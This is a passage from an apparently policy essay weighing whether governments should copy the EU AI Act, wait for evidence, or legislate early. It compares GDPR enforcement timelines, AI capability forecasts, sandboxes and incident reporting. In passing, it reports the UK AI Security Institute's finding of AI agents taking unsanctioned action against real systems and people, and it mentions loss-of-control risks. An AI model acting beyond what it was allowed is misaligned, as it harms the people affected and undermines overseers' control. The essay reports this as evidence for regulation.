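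The federal government has since turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 the White House and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. A company that breaks such a promise does not face fines like those the AI Office can impose.

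Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that the EU renewed its push for a global pact after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

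## Whether countries should wait and learn before regulating AI

Most governments have no AI law yet, and nobody will know before 2028 how the AI Act's high-risk rules work in practice. A government can align with the EU now, wait until there are results to study, or pass its own law now and plan to revise it as evidence arrives.

### The case for each course

The best reason to align with the EU now is that many companies will have to meet European requirements anyway. A Chilean maker of medical software that sells in Spain would pay little extra to meet Chilean rules like the EU's, but would have to do the compliance work twice if the two sets of rules were incompatible. Siegmann and Anderljung gave this reason, and also thought that other governments might expect the European rules to be good. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, recommends that Britain align with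 the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems, because the EU's larger market makes its rules more likely than Britain's to spread abroad. The paper also predicts that most of AI's economic gains will come from using it rather than developing it. If so, a country with no leading developer loses little by putting strict duties on developers, and its citizens get protection at once.

A bill modelled on a foreign law can still stall at home. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, surveyed places that host no developer of the most capable models, among them the EU, Brazil, India, Japan and South Korea. One Chilean expert told them the government had modelled its AI bill closely on the EU's AI Act, and that academics, companies and civil society had all opposed the bill at the hearings. Neither of the two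 Chileans they consulted expected the bill to go further in its present form.

The argument for waiting is strongest where the regulator would be weak and the European model is still changing. The EU has postponed its main high-risk duties by 16 months and softened its rule on staff training, so a country that had copied the 2024 text would now be enforcing duties that Europe has delayed or dropped. *Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, argues that in a field moving this fast a law must be good before it can be influential as a model. ITIF goes further and advises poorer countries to reject wholesale adoption of EU-style AI rules and to write flexible ones with their neighbours. Peru shows the risk of legislating early without the means to enforce. According to the think tank CEPA, it has two AI laws that echo the EU's and seventeen more bills, but analysts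 warn that it lacks the oversight to enforce them.

Some governments delay regulating AI to compete rather than to learn from other countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the view that a country racing for the lead in AI should postpone regulation until it has won. This strategy works only if moving faster creates a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. A country with no leading developer has no such race to win, so it needs another reason to wait.

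Scholars call the approach of legislating early and learning afterwards experimentalist governance. Governments that face the same uncertain problem each choose their own instruments, watch one another's results and copy what works. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that the AI Act fits this description better than it fits Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect. The Act mostly sets procedures and leaves the standards for later. It also regulates high-risk uses and general-purpose models separately. If controls on the models turn out to remove most of the danger from their later uses, the EU could come to rely on those controls and let the rules on uses become less important, or the reverse.

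Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the first objective of AI regulation should be to produce evidence. They set out 15 goals for such rules and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more. They also warn that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. On their argument, the main weakness of waiting is that it depends on another government having written rules that produce useful evidence.

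### Counting the years

The GDPR gives a rough idea of how long such a wait would be. The table counts the full months from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, to several events. It then adds those intervals to two dates in the AI Act: 2 August 2026, when the Commission could first enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and 2 December 2027, when the duties for listed high-risk uses such as hiring begin.

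| Event | Date | After the GDPR's start | Same interval for AI models | Same interval for high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France fines Google, acting alone | January 2019 | 7 months | March 2027 | July 2028 |
| Ireland fines Twitter, the first big cross-border case | December 2020 | 2 years 6 months | February 2029 | June 2030 |
| Ireland fines WhatsApp €225 million | September 2021 | 3 years 3 months | November 2029 | March 2031 |
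| India enacts its law | August 2023 | 5 years 2 months | October 2031 | February 2033 |
| India's law takes nearly full effect | May 2027 | 8 years 11 months | July 2035 | November 2036 |

A country that regulated AI models on the schedule India followed for data protection would pass a law in October 2031 and start protecting people under it in July 2035. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, every date in the last column would be eight months later.

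Fines and judgments also come sooner than studies of a law's effects. The cloud-computing study appeared nearly six years after the GDPR began to apply. With the same delay, a similar study of the AI Act would appear in 2032 for its rules on models and in 2033 for its rules on high-risk uses.

The AI Act could produce decisions on models faster than this, because the Commission handles those cases alone. If the Commission reached a major decision as quickly as France did, the decision would come in March 2027. If a government then took a year to draft and pass a law (India's expert committee took that long to write a draft alone) and three months to bring it into force, as Vietnam did with its AI law, people would be protected from about the middle of 2028.

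That is close to the shortest wait a country could plan for, and it would rest on a single decision that courts might later undo, as happened with the Amazon fine. For hiring software, the same fast timeline could not finish before late 2029.

### What AI may look like by then

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would prefer to the world's best human research team working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no large, deliberate slowdown in development. If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, the EU's duties for high-risk uses will begin only four weeks before the end of that year, and even the mid-2028 law would come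 too late to shape its arrival.

Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Because their forecast moved so far on one estimate, it could move back. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3, and one of the group's supporting methods relies on staff reporting their own productivity. But the slowest of their simple methods still gives mid-2028, so the conclusion does not depend on one model.

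In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their group's first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced.

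This gradual view gives a government more time to watch how hospitals, banks and employers use AI, but it only partly supports waiting. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform now and call resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm, the most neglected defence. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. A hospital's procurement rules can delay a diagnostic system for years, but nothing similar delays a criminal who uses the same model to break into the hospital's computers.

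The fast forecast does not support copying the AI Act either. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would hold back the technology until the rules are ready. A country with no leading developer would have to pursue this mainly through diplomacy.

### Where the comparison with data protection breaks down

Waiting for evidence makes sense when early mistakes are small and repairable. Data protection comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again, but a regulator can order a company to delete a database or change a sign-up screen before more customers use it. Similarly, if hiring software turns out to reject older applicants unfairly, an authority can order the provider to correct it, and the applicants can seek compensation.

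Other AI harms would not leave countries time to revise a first law. Schwab and colleagues point to systems that help people make biological or chemical weapons and to systems that humans can no longer control, where harm is hardest to reverse or contain. Regulators should not wait for enforcement cases as evidence of these harms, because the first informative case could be a catastrophe. Tests can provide evidence earlier. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported nineteen incidents, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

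Rules on AI models would also cover far fewer companies than the GDPR. The GDPR applies to every bakery with a customer list, while a few companies in the US and China build most of the leading models. Having so few companies makes supervision easier, but it also makes the effects of the rules harder to study. The better GDPR studies used American firms as a comparison group. AI developers release much the same model everywhere, so economists will have few unaffected models for comparison, and regulators will decide too few cases to reveal a pattern. A government that waits ten years for statistics on model rules may still find hardly any.

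Crum expects the market for AI applications to be much more fragmented than that of internet platforms, because customers can replace one model with another and software firms adapt systems to particular users. A provider of credit-scoring or hiring software may well sell one version in Germany and another in Thailand. For these products, the data protection record is a reasonable guide, and a later adopter could eventually compare how different countries' rules have worked.

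Whether European rules protect people elsewhere depends on what companies have to change. For example, a model's ability to produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. If a European rule makes the developer fix this in the model itself, a child in Nairobi gains as much as one in Paris, but a rule that requires only documents need not help anyone in Nairobi. Schwab and colleagues summarise Christoph's argument that a provider can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the legal minimum at low cost, because building the model was the expensive part. They also cite Iradukunda, who replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so companies that signed the code would find it too expensive to make separate versions.

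Countries that wait can rely partly on European regulation for model safety, but few laws cover it. In their detailed count, Schwab and colleagues identify only two that require developers to evaluate their models, the EU's and South Korea's, and their paper's abstract mentions only the EU's. South Korea is not yet fining anyone, and the analyst Anton Leicht, whose critique the paper discusses, considers European enforcement politically fragile. He concludes that countries without a leading developer should concentrate on how people use AI models.

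Enforcement data will also be hard to compare. Even under a single regulation, counts of GDPR fines differed by €1 billion. With AI, countries have not agreed on what to count. Schwab and colleagues found loss of control described in four ways:

- Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates forbid AI to hurt or deceive humans autonomously.
- New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch.
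- India's guidelines want a human to approve critical actions.
- The EU's code of practice obliges a developer not to proceed in certain circumstances.

No two of these laws share a threshold. California's law on the most powerful models requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which have no direct counterpart in the AI Act. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) therefore compares each country's laws, standards and agency powers as a whole. This is sensible but makes it harder to tell which rule caused which result.

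### Devices for learning, and whether they have worked

Data protection laws contained several devices that lawmakers could have used to learn.

| Device | Where data protection had it | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| General review | GDPR, every four years from 2020 | Reviews in 2020 and 2024, but no proposal to amend the text until 2025 |
| Review of one institution by a deadline | Brazil's 2019 law on its authority, the ANPD | The government made the ANPD independent in 2022, within the deadline |
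| Expiry date | European Commission's adequacy decision for the UK | The Commission re-examined British law in 2025 and renewed the decision |
| Commencement in steps | India; grace periods in Brazil, Thailand and Saudi Arabia | Mostly time to prepare; Saudi Arabia rewrote its law |
| Sandbox | Not in the GDPR, but a few regulators, beginning with Britain's, opened their own | Advice for the companies taking part |
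| Required evaluation | GDPR impact assessments for risky uses | Companies keep the results unless a high risk remains |
| Incident reports | Breach reports in most recent laws | So many in Europe that the Commission wants a higher threshold |
| Exchange between regulators | European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and regional networks | Binding decisions that raised several Irish fines |

Narrow reviews with a deadline did better than general ones. Brazil's government had two years to settle one question and did so. The GDPR's reviewers had to consider the entire law and could recommend waiting, which they did twice. An expiry date puts even more pressure on officials, because the rule ends if they do nothing. ITIF notes that the UK's adequacy decision was the only one with an expiry date. Putting one on an entire AI law would be risky, because a deadlocked parliament could leave people without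 protection.

The 2024 text of the AI Act also requires a general review, with the Commission's first full evaluation due to lawmakers by 2 August 2029. Under the original schedule, the high-risk duties would have applied for three years by then. Since the postponement, they will have applied for only 20 months. If enforcement moved at the GDPR's pace, the Commission would have no major cross-border decision on hiring software to evaluate.

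Lawmakers can learn from phasing in a law only if they study the early steps before the later ones begin. The closest example is the AI Act's early duty on staff training, which the EU changed after companies complained. The second step of India's data protection law opened applications to a Board with no members, so nobody could learn from it.

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision before full release. The EU AI Act requires member states to provide them. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) found that the European sandboxes were too new for a meaningful comparison of their designs, and that national authorities were struggling to resource them. It also reported that the states moving first were keen on the competitive advantage. That motive could limit what regulators learn, since a country trying to attract companies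 may be reluctant to announce that their products are unsafe. Participation is also voluntary, and careless companies probably won't take part.

Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing or checking AI across sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but only six of those provisions were in binding law. Ninety allowed companies to assess themselves, and most named a kind of test without defining what counts as failing. For other countries, the larger problem is lack of disclosure. Among provisions on assessing wide-scale risks, fewer than a quarter require anyone to send the result to a named authority. Late adopters can't learn from findings that never leave the company, which was also a problem with the GDPR's impact assessments.

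The EU is trying to do better with one kind of assessment. From December 2027, certain organisations must examine how high-risk AI affects fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk reports that they will have to use a Commission template, now published in draft, and notify a national authority of the results. If the authorities publish even summaries, a ministry in Jakarta could compare several hundred assessments of hiring software in the same format, a resource that did not exist for data protection.

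The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has no statutory mandate. It tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot force a company to change anything. Schwab and colleagues count eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, and only the EU's can act on its findings. Yet foreign lawmakers can learn more from the British institute's published account of agents misbehaving in tests than from most of the binding provisions.

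Of these devices, incident reports have the best record of producing evidence that changed a proposal, though the Commission took until 2025 to act on Europe's breach reports. AI reporting is starting with gaps that earlier experience should have closed. Gomez and colleagues, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, compared the Californian and European rules and found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. Near-miss reports are the most valuable reports a regulator could receive about irreversible harms. Aviation authorities have collected them for decades because a pattern of near misses can reveal a fault before a crash.

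Regulators have also begun to share what they know. According to Uuk, officials met on 18 November 2026 at the AI Board, where EU member states co-ordinate, and compared their experience of sandboxes, staff training, inspections and banned practices. Such meetings can spread a lesson years before a study does, but they rarely leave a public record, and most countries outside the EU have no seat. Bhatt and Burman recommended harmonising rules between developing countries, but warned that neighbours would first have to agree on basic concepts. A regional group could at least adopt a shared form for reporting incidents.

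### Who pays for the wait

The strongest objection to waiting is that people go unprotected in the meantime, as Indians largely did during the five years their data protection law was being redrafted. People in a country without an AI law are usually better protected than that, because employment, consumer and data protection law already cover many uses of AI. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies governing AI in their sample had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Under its existing powers, for instance, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects licensed financial firms to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year.

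These existing powers apply to banks, employers and hospitals, but seldom to the company that trained the model. A government can therefore postpone a law on hiring software with only modest harm if it enforces the laws it has, but postponing a law on model safety would leave it with almost no powers in that area.

Waiting also lets others set the rules. Industry helps write Europe's AI standards and its code of practice, and once companies have built their products around them, a later country will find it hard to ask for something different. A country could also have followed the negotiation of the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI closely and still had no influence on it. Eleven states from outside the organisation helped negotiate the treaty, but none were from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee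 only in 2025, after the text was final.

Large firms can shape the evidence as well as the rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US federal agencies, warns of "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of their submissions. The study distinguishes advocates, whose evidence narrows a regulator's options, from honest brokers, whose evidence widens them. The GDPR's record suggests that the balance between them matters, since researchers measured the law's costs but not the privacy that people gained. A government that waits for the AI Act's results could easily receive a similarly one-sided account, because companies can measure their compliance costs but nobody records which applicants avoided rejection because a system was fairer.

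Early adoption also hurts small firms, because compliance costs weigh most on them. A large developer can afford a legal department in every country that copies the AI Act with small variations. This is a good argument against twenty slightly different versions of the whole law, but a weaker one against a short law that applies only to the few companies building the most capable models and requires them to send a national authority the incident reports and test results they already owe the AI Office. The extra cost to those companies would be small, and the country would begin to collect its own evidence instead of waiting for Europe's.
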